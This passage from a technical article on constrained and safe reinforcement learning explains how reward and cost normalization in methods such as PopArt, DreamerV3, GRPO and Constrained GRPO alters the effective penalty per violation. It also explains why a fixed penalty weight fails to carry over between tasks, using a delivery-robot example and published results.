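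Some programs clip rewards without dividing them first. The deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games in 2015, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which can earn up to 1,600 points, counted as 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues object that an agent trained this way mostly maximizes how often it scores rather than how much, which may change its behavior. If penalties were clipped the same way, an agent would receive the same penalty for scratching a parcel as for injuring a pedestrian.

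### Normalizing the cost as well

OmniSafe can also normalize the cost, using separate statistics. If σ_r and σ_c are the standard deviations of the reward and cost, the agent maximizes r/σ_r − λc/σ_c, apart from constants and clipping. The effective weight on the raw cost is λσ_r/σ_c, so the trade-off between reward and cost doesn't depend on the units of either. If the programmer logs each collision as 5 instead of 1, σ_c also grows fivefold and the change cancels.

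Harm is usually rare, though, and σ_c depends on how rare it is. If a share p of steps has a cost of 1 and the rest have none, σ_c is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 when half the steps are unsafe and about 0.1 when 1% are. Before any clipping, an agent that improves from 50% unsafe steps to 1% therefore faces about five times the penalty for each further collision. With OmniSafe's clip at 5, a collision counts as 5 whenever fewer than one step in 26 is unsafe, however rare collisions become.

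Subtracting the mean cost also gives the delivery robot a slight incentive to take a slower route, because each safe step then has a negative normalized cost. At a collision rate of 1%, that cost is −0.1 per safe step.

*Lagrangian Methods*, from the SafePO set of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, reports that normalizing observations consistently improved results but normalizing rewards did not, particularly for hopping and walking robots with speed limits. SafePO's example code normalizes only observations.

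A published value of λ therefore means little without the normalization settings. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* lists separate switches for normalizing rewards, costs and the advantages computed from each. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. If any of these switches differ, two developers with the same λ can trade reward against cost at very different rates. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots that follow camera images and language instructions, also normalizes reward and cost separately before combining them, but does so within groups of sampled attempts.

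Another option is to put fixed bounds on the safety term. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) keeps a normalized safety term between −1 and 0 to make its influence easier to control. However, rescaling the reward still changes the trade-off between reward and safety.

### Constraints checked at the end of an episode

Some requirements produce a signal only once per episode. For example, a hybrid vehicle may have to finish its trip with a certain battery charge. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) shows how normalization can weaken the learning signal at the moment such a requirement applies.

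The method runs several simulated trips at once and, at each step, records the total reward still to come. These totals vary widely between trips at early steps, when they include thousands of future rewards, but much less at the last step, when only one reward remains. Dividing all the totals by one standard deviation therefore leaves a very small signal at the last step. If each of 3,605 steps added the same amount of independent variation, the standard deviation at the last step would be about 2% of the overall standard deviation.

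Rownak and colleagues instead compute a separate standard deviation for each step, with a minimum value so that dividing by it doesn't magnify noise when all trips are nearly alike. They subtract additional penalties for missing the battery target after normalizing. The effective weight of a penalty added at that stage would normally drift, but their software raises one of the penalty weights whenever too few trips meet the target.

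In simulations of a 3,605-step trip, the new method kept an average of 75.4% of trips within the battery limits, compared with 27.4% for a standard method with a learned multiplier. The new method's return was within 3.7% of the optimum. The two methods differ in several ways besides normalization, and removing either the additional penalties or the learned multiplier made the new method worse, so the comparison can't show how much the normalization contributed.

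### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed normalizing the network's predictions instead of clipping the rewards. Their method, PopArt, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns the network is learning to predict. The network predicts a normalized value g, and PopArt converts it back to the original scale as σg + μ.

Changing σ or μ would normally change every prediction, including correct ones. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time. It multiplies the layer's weights by σ_old/σ_new and changes its constant term to match, so the converted predictions stay exactly the same and only the scale on which the network learns changes.

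PopArt is safer for penalties than dividing the reward alone. If the designer trains on r − λc, PopArt preserves λ because it normalizes the prediction of the combined return. It also needs no clipping, because the normalized returns are already bounded. If each new return moves the running statistics by a fraction β, no normalized return can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude, which is about 100 when β is 0.0001.

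*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested PopArt on a single agent that learned 57 Atari games together. With unclipped rewards, the agent's median score was 101% of human performance, while the same kind of agent without PopArt scored close to 0%. With clipped rewards, the median was 110% with PopArt and about 60% without it.

In *Observe and Look Further* (2018), PopArt performed significantly worse than a method that compresses large predicted returns through a fixed function, possibly because the training data contained very high rewards from the start and the network made damaging updates before the running statistics had adapted. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression had become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards on Atari.

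A rare, large penalty still distorts PopArt's normalization. Suppose returns have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, β is 0.0001, and a single collision produces a return of −1,000. The collision raises σ to about 10, so differences between ordinary returns are about a tenth as large after normalization. Even if no other collision occurs, this one's contribution to the variance takes about 46,000 updates to shrink from 100 to 1.

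PopArt also leaves the choice of λ where it was. Because it preserves the exchange rate exactly, it preserves a bad one too.

### Return normalization in DreamerV3

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used normalization to make a single weight for an exploration bonus work across more than 150 tasks. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a model of its surroundings and practises on trajectories that the model predicts. The bonus rewards the entropy of the agent's actions, and the right weight for it normally depends on the reward scale.

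DreamerV3 computes S, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, and smooths it over time. It divides the returns by S only when S is above 1. With this rule, Hafner and colleagues kept the entropy coefficient at 0.0003 for every task, from Atari games to collecting diamonds in *Minecraft*.

The algebra is the same as for a penalty added after the division. In the original reward units, the coefficient is 0.0003 × max(1, S), so it changes with S. This is desirable for exploration, because the bonus is meant to keep the agent trying alternatives, and its proper size depends on what else the agent could earn. A safety penalty added in the same way would be larger when the agent's returns varied more, even though the harm done by a collision doesn't depend on those returns.

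The minimum of 1 is there for sparse rewards. Hafner and colleagues explain that dividing by a standard deviation can fail in that case, because the standard deviation is close to zero and the division greatly magnifies the rewards. The minimum also limits how far the method can cancel a change of units. If the robot's returns range from 6 to 10, S is about 4. Multiplying the rewards by 10 doesn't change the returns after division, but multiplying them by 0.1 reduces the range to 0.4, so DreamerV3 divides by 1 and leaves the smaller returns as they are.

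Percentiles have an advantage when the reward includes a penalty. If fewer than 5% of returns contain a collision, those returns mostly fall outside the measured range, so even a huge penalty barely affects S. This normalization also does not clip the penalty. But if the share of returns with a collision rises above 5%, a penalty of 100 points enters the range and S climbs towards 100.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) adapted an earlier version of DreamerV3 to tasks with a separate cost in *SafeDreamer*. They report that sparsity and uneven distribution made costs hard to predict, so they trained the cost predictor on ln(1 + x) instead of the raw cost x. One variant earned rewards similar to those of an earlier method while reducing costs by 94.3%.

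The logarithm has its own drawback when harm is rare. In the formula as Huang and colleagues write it, the predictor averages on the logarithmic scale before converting back. Suppose a state leads to a cost of 20 one time in 100 and to no cost otherwise. The expected cost is 0.2, but the average of the logarithms is 0.030, which converts back to about 0.03, so the predictor understates the expected cost by a factor of more than six. The 2025 version of DreamerV3 avoids this error by converting to the original scale before averaging.

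DreamerV3 used the same entropy coefficient for all its tasks, but fixed settings did not carry over to safety. Huang and colleagues recommend that anyone applying their method to other safety tasks try several scales for the initial multiplier and for the settings that control how it changes.

### MO-MPO

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) introduces MO-MPO, which replaces weights on rewards with limits on how far each objective can move the policy. For every objective, such as speed or avoiding collisions, the method learns to predict the future return Q of each action. It then computes an improved policy for that objective alone, proportional to

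π · exp(Q/η),

where π is the current policy. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, but here the designer doesn't choose η. The designer chooses ε, the largest permitted KL divergence between the current policy and the improved one, and the algorithm finds the η that meets this limit. Finally, it trains one new policy to imitate all the improved policies together. An objective with a larger ε has more influence on the result.

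Multiplying one objective by 100 multiplies its Q by 100. The algorithm finds an η that is also 100 times as large, so Q/η and the improved policy stay the same. The designer's preferences therefore don't depend on the scale of any reward or cost, and the algorithm uses no running standard deviation.

Sparse costs remain difficult because, in most situations, every available action may be equally safe, and the predicted costs then differ only through estimation error. If a whole batch consists of such situations, the algorithm can still reach the limit ε by choosing a very small η, which magnifies the errors until they move the policy as much as a real danger would. The problem is smaller when the batch also includes situations with real differences in cost, because the algorithm uses one η for the whole batch.

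The limit ε also can't be set directly from an acceptable number of collisions, because it measures a change in the policy. A designer who wants at most one collision per delivery must try different values and count the resulting collisions. In the experiments, MO-MPO produced a range of good compromises between objectives, but this required training with a relatively large number of ε settings. The paper lists this amount of training as a limitation.

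## Several rewards normalized within groups of samples

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has been a popular way to train language models by reinforcement learning since 2024. Instead of keeping running statistics, it computes a new mean and standard deviation for every prompt. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, for example 8 or 16, and the software scores each one. The advantage of answer i is

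A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage changes the probability more, though the algorithm limits the size of each update. For a robot, a group consists of several attempts from the same starting point. Many older algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead.

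Normalizing a single reward cancels its unit. If there is also a cost, the designer can either normalize the combined total or normalize the reward and cost separately before combining them.

### Summing first or normalizing first

Suppose the delivery robot makes four attempts at the same delivery. It earns 1 point for arriving on time, a collision has a cost of 1, and λ is 1. The first attempt is on time but hits something, the second is on time and safe, and the other two are late and safe.

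If the software sums first, the four totals are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. If it normalizes first, the rewards become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the costs become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The advantages are then the normalized rewards minus the normalized costs. The table shows both results and the effect of multiplying the rewards by 10.

| Attempt | Sum first | Normalize first | Sum first, rewards × 10 | Normalize first, rewards × 10 |
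|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, collision | −0.58 | −0.73 | **+0.89** | −0.73 |
| On time, safe | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| Late, safe | −0.58 | −0.42 | −1.00 | −0.42 |
| Late, safe | −0.58 | −0.42 | −1.00 | −0.42 |

At the original scale, both methods discourage the collision. With larger rewards, summing first gives the colliding attempt an advantage of +0.89, so training makes the collision more likely. This is the ordinary rescaling failure, and dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't prevent it. Normalizing each reward first gives the same advantages as at the original scale.

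In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed normalizing each reward before summing them, so that designers would not have to tune reward scales by hand. They proved that the result does not depend on the unit or zero point of any reward. They also measured each reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. For independent rewards in a large group, summing before normalizing makes this correlation equal to the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 with this method, but both are 0.71 if each reward is normalized first.

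One experiment trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the model optimized for readability so heavily that it stopped writing Japanese characters. A judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the software normalized the rewards before combining them.

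Neither of those rewards had a meaningful unit, so giving them equal influence was a reasonable starting point. A safety weight does have a meaningful unit if the designer chose it as a number of points per collision. As with running statistics, separate normalization makes the effective weight λσ_R/σ_C, but here σ_R and σ_C are the group's own standard deviations of reward and cost. In the robot's group, the effective weight is 1.15 points per collision at the original scale and 11.5 after the rewards grow tenfold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that TRL, a library for training language models, has a configuration setting for normalizing rewards before combining them. A developer who changes that setting but keeps λ the same changes the effective penalty per collision.

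### What the shared divisor distorts

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) argue that summing before normalizing is especially harmful when the algorithm adjusts the weights itself. Their method, Constrained GRPO, sets a maximum rate for each kind of violation, such as 1% of attempts, and enforces it with a Lagrange multiplier. A softmax, which turns any set of numbers z into positive weights that sum to one, produces these multipliers and the reward's weight, λ_R.

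For one group of samples, let N_R be the direction in which to change the network's parameters to raise the reward, and N_k the direction that raises cost k. If S is the weighted total and σ_S its standard deviation, summing first gives the update

g = (λ_R N_R − Σ λ_k N_k) / σ_S.

Raising λ_k changes the numerator, as the designer would expect, but it also changes σ_S. The effect on the update is

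∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + g · Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S²,

where Cov is the covariance within the group. Their sensitivity theorem carries this through the softmax:

∂g/∂z_k = λ_k (∂g/∂λ_k − Σ_j λ_j ∂g/∂λ_j),

where the sum covers the reward and all the costs. Normalizing first removes the covariance term, because no component's divisor depends on the weights. The only remaining link is that the softmax weights must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others.

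Within a single group, changing one multiplier does not change the balance between the reward and the other constraints, contrary to what Girgis and colleagues conclude from this. The covariance term is a multiple of g, so it changes the update's length but not its direction. The reward and cost k enter g with coefficients λ_R/σ_S and λ_k/σ_S, so the ratio of cost k's coefficient to the reward's is λ_k/λ_R for any σ_S. When the software sums first, the last sum in the theorem is exactly zero, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves g unchanged. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) likewise prove in *CorrGRPO* that replacing one shared divisor with another preserves the direction of a group's reward-driven update.

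Summing before normalizing does distort the weights if the designer meant them to apply to standardized units. Girgis and colleagues show that summing first is equivalent to normalizing each component and then giving cost k a weight of λ_kσ_C/σ_S and the reward a weight of λ_Rσ_R/σ_S. In the robot's group with rewards multiplied by 10, these weights are 0.09 for the cost and 1.05 for the reward, although λ is 1. If the designer meant a penalty of 1 point per collision, however, summing first keeps that rate and normalizing first changes it. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original unnormalized objective.

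The more serious distortion arises across groups, because each group has its own σ_S. Suppose half the robot's groups look like the example, and the other half have the same rewards but no collisions. The designer raises λ from 1 to 10. In the groups with a collision, σ_S rises from 0.43 to 4.06, so the push against each unit of cost, λ/σ_S, grows by only 7%, from 2.31 to 2.46. The push for each point of reward falls from 2.31 to 0.25 in those groups but stays at 2 in the groups without collisions. Most of the push for speed now comes from the groups without collisions, which contain no information about safety.

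The size of a weight has no effect when its term is the only one that varies within a group. If every attempt in the group has the same cost, the totals differ only through λ_R R, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels λ_R, so the reward has its full effect however small its weight is. If every attempt earns the same reward, λ cancels instead, and a penalty weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

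An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that the balance between groups matters. Their method, CorrGRPO, divides the summed rewards by a number computed from the correlations between components, which is equivalent to multiplying each group's GRPO advantages by a positive factor. This raised the share of programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved from 15.8% to 24.1%. The factor changes both the balance between groups and the overall size of the updates, so the gain may come from either.

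CorrGRPO doesn't protect a penalty weight from rescaling. Correlations have no units, so the divisor stays the same when rewards grow tenfold, and the advantages grow with the rewards. In the robot example, the colliding attempt's advantage would rise from −0.27 to +4.62.

### Constrained GRPO in a gridworld, on roads and in arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues compared both methods in a 10 × 10 gridworld, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. The agent earns 1 point at the goal and none elsewhere. Lava covers 20% of the squares, and a battery charge below 10% counts as a violation. The limit on each kind of violation was 1%.

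Over five runs, normalizing before summing gave steadier training, and the violation rates rose towards their limits as the agent used its allowed violations to reach more goals. With summing first, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. The cancellation can explain this, because many groups early in training contain no attempt that reaches the goal. Every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, so even a tiny penalty has its full effect.

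Girgis and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried nine fixed lava weights from 0 to 1. When they summed the rewards before normalizing, the smallest positive weight, 0.01, reduced visits to lava almost to the minimum, and larger weights made little further difference. When they normalized each reward before summing, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

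The driving experiment used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded road scenes. A model with 3 billion parameters planned four seconds of driving for each scene. It scored zero if it caused a collision, left the drivable area, drove in the wrong direction or ran a red light. Otherwise its score was a weighted average of progress, comfort and similar measures.

Some versions were trained on a fixed weighted sum of three safety measures and this average. "Equal" weights were 0.25 each. "Informed" weights were based on the starting model's behaviour. They were 0.8 for staying in the drivable area, where that model was weakest, 0.1 for avoiding collisions, and 0.05 for each of the other two terms. The constrained versions required each safety measure to hold 99% of the time. PPO-Lagrangian, an older method with learned multipliers and a critic, had the same targets.

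| Training | Stays in drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal weights, sum first | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal weights, normalize first | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Informed weights, sum first | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
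| Informed weights, normalize first | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| 99% constraints, sum first | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| 99% constraints, normalize first | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 | **0.774** | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.721 | 0.737 | **0.536** |

(The first three columns of results are for real scenes. The synthetic scenes start the car in an awkward position that it has to correct.)

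Every version with fixed weights drove worse than the model it started from. When the software summed the rewards before normalizing them, more than tripling the drivable-area weight raised compliance only from 62.5% to 64.3%. When it normalized each reward before summing, the same change raised compliance by more than 10 points.

The cancellation also predicts this difference. If all 16 attempts in a group stay on the road and avoid collisions, they differ only in progress and comfort, and summing the rewards before normalizing pushes for these at full strength even with a weight of 0.05. The constrained version that summed first had the same problem: its weight for the drivable area rose almost to the maximum of 1 during training, but compliance stayed below 99% while the car kept pursuing progress.

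Learned multipliers made a larger difference than the order of normalization. On real scenes, replacing informed weights with constraints raised the score by 0.28 when rewards were summed before normalization and by 0.15 when they were normalized first. But the best constrained GRPO model still fell short of its 99% targets on these test scenes, with 92.8% compliance for the drivable area. PPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't use group normalization, had fewer collisions and did better on the synthetic scenes, though it made less progress.

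The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers, the right format and a whole-number result. Normalizing first raised the share of correct answers from 64% to 71% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 75% to 80% at 3 billion and from 73% to 89% at 7 billion.

The largest model's answers also averaged 257 tokens instead of 120, so part of its gain came from giving up brevity, as it should when a constraint on correctness is binding. The correctness targets were 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. Every model met its target on the training problems but missed it on the test.

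*SafeDojo* applies Constrained GRPO to a robot arm and reports that, in scenes with obstacles near the target, the arm succeeded without collisions in 8.25 percentage points more attempts than with the best alternative. The alternatives also differed in how they learned and what data they used, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

### GDPO and rewards that are easy to earn

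Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend normalizing first for another reason, which is that summing discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the other answer earns both, the advantages are the same. GDPO normalizes each reward separately, so the second case gives −1.41 and 1.41. It then rescales the advantages across a batch of many prompts to stop the updates from growing as developers add rewards. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size; the robot's example divides by the group size.)

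Part of this loss occurs even with a single reward, since a reward of 0 or 2 gives the same GRPO advantages as a reward of 0 or 1. The rest may not be a loss, because a designer who gives two rewards equal weight treats answers with the same total as equally good. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous rewards for image captions and proves that GRPO can't distinguish answers with equal totals, but the same is true of any weighted sum.

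When each reward is normalized separately, answers with equal totals can get different advantages, depending on how rare each success is in the group. Suppose two of four answers are well formatted but wrong, one is correct but badly formatted, and one is neither correct nor well formatted. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so summing before normalizing gives the first three answers the same advantage. Normalizing first gives 0.42 to each well-formatted answer and 0.73 to the correct one, because correctness is rarer in this group. If two answers were correct but badly formatted and only one was well formatted but wrong, the well-formatted answer would get the larger advantage.

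Sometimes both methods give every answer in a group the same advantage. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers receive 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the normalized rewards are equal and opposite and cancel. Liu and colleagues state that the advantages are non-zero.

GDPO usually did better than GRPO in the experiments. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format, scoring 0%. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so unequal scales may have contributed to that failure.

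Other groups report smaller or less consistent gains. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found an average improvement of 2% over GRPO. In coding tests by Hu and colleagues, the two methods had nearly identical averages at three model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the fourth.

Even when rewards are on the same scale, their weights may not determine which one takes priority in training. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They fixed the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length. They also tried a conditioned length reward, given to short answers only if they were correct. The table shows how many answers exceeded the limit on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 85.6% before training.

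| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Without the condition, weighting correctness four times as heavily as length barely relaxed the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to write short answers much faster than it learns to solve problems, so it improves on the easier reward first.

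The cancellation may partly explain why GRPO responded so little to the weight, since the rewards of 16 wrong answers to the same problem differ only because of length. It can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO doesn't cancel the weight and responded almost as little to changes in it. The shape of the return–cost frontier may also contribute. If the model can shorten nearly all its answers with only a small loss of accuracy, the frontier has a sharp corner, and a wide range of weights leads to that corner.

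Conditioning had a larger effect than any of the weights. With both weights at 1, it raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. With conditioning, each reduction in the length weight allowed more long answers, though under GDPO most of the increase came from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75.

The robot's designer could similarly award the point for a delivery only if there was no collision. The four attempts would earn 0, 1, 0 and 0, and multiplying the rewards by any positive number would leave the advantages unchanged. But a delivery with a collision would then score the same as a late, safe one, so the robot would have no reason to prefer being late to colliding. A designer who accepts one collision per delivery couldn't express that with this reward either.

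Conditioning also did poorly in the driving experiment. The NAVSIM-v2 score is a conditioned reward, since any serious violation reduces it to zero. When Girgis and colleagues used GRPO to train directly on that score, the trained model scored 0.612 on real scenes, below the starting model's 0.651. They suggest that the learning signal disappears whenever a violation occurs, no matter how good the rest of the drive is.

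### The price of a violation depends on its frequency

Normalizing the cost separately makes the penalty depend on how often violations occur, as it does with running statistics. In small groups, the penalty can change abruptly from one group to the next. Suppose the robot makes eight attempts and a collision has a cost of 1. If one attempt has a collision, its normalized cost is √7, or about 2.6. If four attempts have collisions, each has a normalized cost of 1. If seven do, each has a normalized cost of about 0.38, and the safe attempt has a normalized cost of about −2.6.

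Group size also matters, because a single violation in a group of G attempts has a normalized cost of √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for 8 attempts, 3.9 for 16 and 7.9 for 64. Enlarging the groups to get more reliable estimates therefore also raises the penalty for rare violations.

Some designers consider this amplification useful. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents that assist caregivers, describes the large normalized advantages of rare safety violations as a way to make sure those violations influence training. Without amplification, an ordinary reward with a large spread could outweigh a rare cost. But the amplification, like clipping, can hide differences in severity. If only one of eight attempts causes harm, its normalized cost is 2.6 whether the raw cost is 0.1 or 100.

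If none of the attempts in a group has a collision, or all of them do, every cost equals the mean and the group provides no safety signal. At one collision per 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight have no collisions. Summing the rewards before normalizing has the same problem, because it also subtracts the group mean. Raising λ can't help in these groups, and a learned multiplier could keep rising without any effect there.

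Costs from a neural network are rarely all equal, which creates the opposite problem. SafeDojo predicts the probability of contact from video. If every attempt in a group is safe, the predictions might run from 0.01 to 0.03, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would make meaningless differences as large as real ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward: the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum.

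Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation they divide by. Chen and colleagues rely on this constant to stabilize a reward that hardly varies within a group, such as a format reward that almost every answer earns. The constant has little effect unless it is comparable in size to the standard deviation.

Rownak and colleagues use a minimum divisor proportional to the average absolute return, which works at any reward scale and suits returns that are large but nearly identical. It would help less with costs close to zero, because the minimum would shrink along with them. A fixed minimum in units of cost would limit the noise, but the designer would have to decide which cost differences are too small to matter.

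## Why a new task needs a new penalty weight

A penalty weight can fail on a new task even when the reward formula, cost signal and normalization settings stay the same. The weight that matches a given budget, λ*, is the slope of the return–cost frontier at that budget. The frontier changes with the task because its slope depends on how the robot moves, what it can hit and how long it can benefit from taking a risk.

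### The delivery robot at a second site

Suppose the company sends the robot to a second site. Points and collisions count exactly as before, but the empty road is now much longer than the route through the market.

| Route | Return J | Expected collisions C | J − λC at λ = 1 | at λ = 2.75 | at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 8 | **6.25** | **5** |
| C | 14 | 3 | **11** | 5.75 | 2 |

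Route B scores higher than A at penalty weights below 7 and higher than C at weights above 2.5. At the old weight of 1, which gave one collision per delivery at the first site, the robot now takes route C through the market and has three collisions per delivery. If the robot were instead given a limit of one collision per delivery, it would still take B.

A weight of 4 works here, but at the first site it kept the robot on the empty road. Only weights between 2.5 and 3 make the robot choose B at both sites, and a designer who has measured just one site has no reason to pick from that range.

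The workable range has changed because the number of points gained per additional collision has changed. A change of units would multiply both ends of the range by the same factor, but the lower end has risen fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.5, and the upper end only from 3 to 7. The average return doesn't reveal the change either, since it is 8.3 points across the three routes at both sites.

The robot's choice may be right. If the designer set λ to 1 because a collision does as much harm as losing one point, then the market is the right route at the second site, where it earns 5 extra points and causes two extra collisions. The weight has failed only if the designer picked it to get one collision per delivery. In most experiments, researchers judge a weight by whether the agent stays within a fixed limit, so they treat the weight as a means of meeting that limit.

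### Hazards, equipment and time

If the penalty weight stays the same, safer streets can lead to more collisions. Suppose traffic at the first site thins by 60%, so that the yard route causes 0.4 collisions per delivery and the market route 1.2, while the returns stay at 6, 9 and 10. At λ = 1 the three routes score 6, 8.6 and 8.8. The robot switches from the yard route to the market route, and its collisions rise from 1 per delivery to 1.2. It switches because the market route's extra return over the yard route has risen from 0.5 points per extra collision to 1.25, which is more than the penalty of 1.

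New equipment can have the opposite effect. A stronger motor might raise the return of the empty road from 6 to 8.5. Crossing the yard then earns only half a point more and still causes one collision, so at λ = 1 the robot stays on the empty road. A designer who would accept one collision for a slightly faster delivery can no longer choose a weight that reliably produces B, because the three routes now lie on a straight line when return is plotted against collisions.

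When a risky action brings later rewards, the penalty weight needed to prevent it depends on how much time the robot has left to collect them. Suppose a crossing causes one collision on average but leads to a road where the robot earns an extra point on every step. With 10 steps left, the crossing gains 10 points per collision, and with 100 steps left it gains 100. A discount factor γ limits the benefit in a similar way. If the robot could use the road forever, the discounted extra points would total 1/(1 − γ), which is about 33 at γ = 0.97 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 to make the robot plan further ahead therefore triples the weight needed to stop it from crossing.

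### The balance shifts during training

The same problem can arise within a single training run. Suppose the robot is still learning to deliver parcels, and only a share p of its deliveries succeed, whichever route it takes. Failed deliveries earn nothing, but collisions happen as often as before. The returns are then 6p, 9p and 10p, and B scores highest at weights between 0.5p and 3p.

At λ = 0.4, the robot starts on the empty road, switches to the yard once 13% of its deliveries succeed, and switches to the market once 80% do. An engineer who checks it halfway through training sees one collision per delivery, but the finished robot has three per delivery.

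A higher weight can stop the robot from learning. At λ = 2, B is the right route for a fully trained robot, but the robot prefers A until two thirds of its deliveries through the yard succeed. If it needs practice in the yard to reach that rate, it may never leave the empty road. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives this as a drawback of fixed penalties. Returns grow during training, so a large penalty can dominate at the start, and the agent may settle on a policy that meets the constraint and achieves little else. Knox and colleagues discussed the same worry as a reason published driving rewards penalize collisions so lightly.

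One remedy is to start with a small weight and raise it during training. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) steadily increased a side-effect penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 over 3.9 million steps. Such a schedule depends on the number of steps, not on what the agent has learned, so an agent that learns a new task more slowly will have learned less by the time it faces the full penalty.

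### Six robots with the same torque limit

Tessler and colleagues tested the same fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots, training each for a million steps. The robots had to move forward while keeping their average motor torque below 25%, to prolong the life of the motors. The cost was the torque on each step. The table shows the average torque, followed by the return.

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 |
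|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 36.7%; 1,313 | 16.6%; 1,012 | 16.7%; 957 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%; 2,990 | 13.9%; −0.4 | 13.9%; −2.4 |
| Hopper | 31.5%; 2,611 | 15.7%; 866 | 14.3%; 329 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%; 3,364 | 13.6%; 824 | 17.8%; 266 |
| Swimmer | 30.4%; 94 | 32.8%; 17 | 2.4%; 12 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%; 617 | 28.5%; 1,152 | 30.5%; 119 |

A coefficient of 0.1 seems to suit Ant, which met the limit and kept 77% of its return. The same coefficient wiped out HalfCheetah's return and left Swimmer and Humanoid above the limit. Walker2d met the limit without any penalty, so the coefficient's only effect was to cut its return by three quarters. A much smaller coefficient, 0.00001, left all six robots above the limit.

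Tessler and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the returns, saying that robots with higher returns need a larger coefficient. HalfCheetah doesn't fit this explanation. Its return without a penalty was more than twice Ant's, yet a coefficient that was acceptable for Ant was far too large for HalfCheetah.

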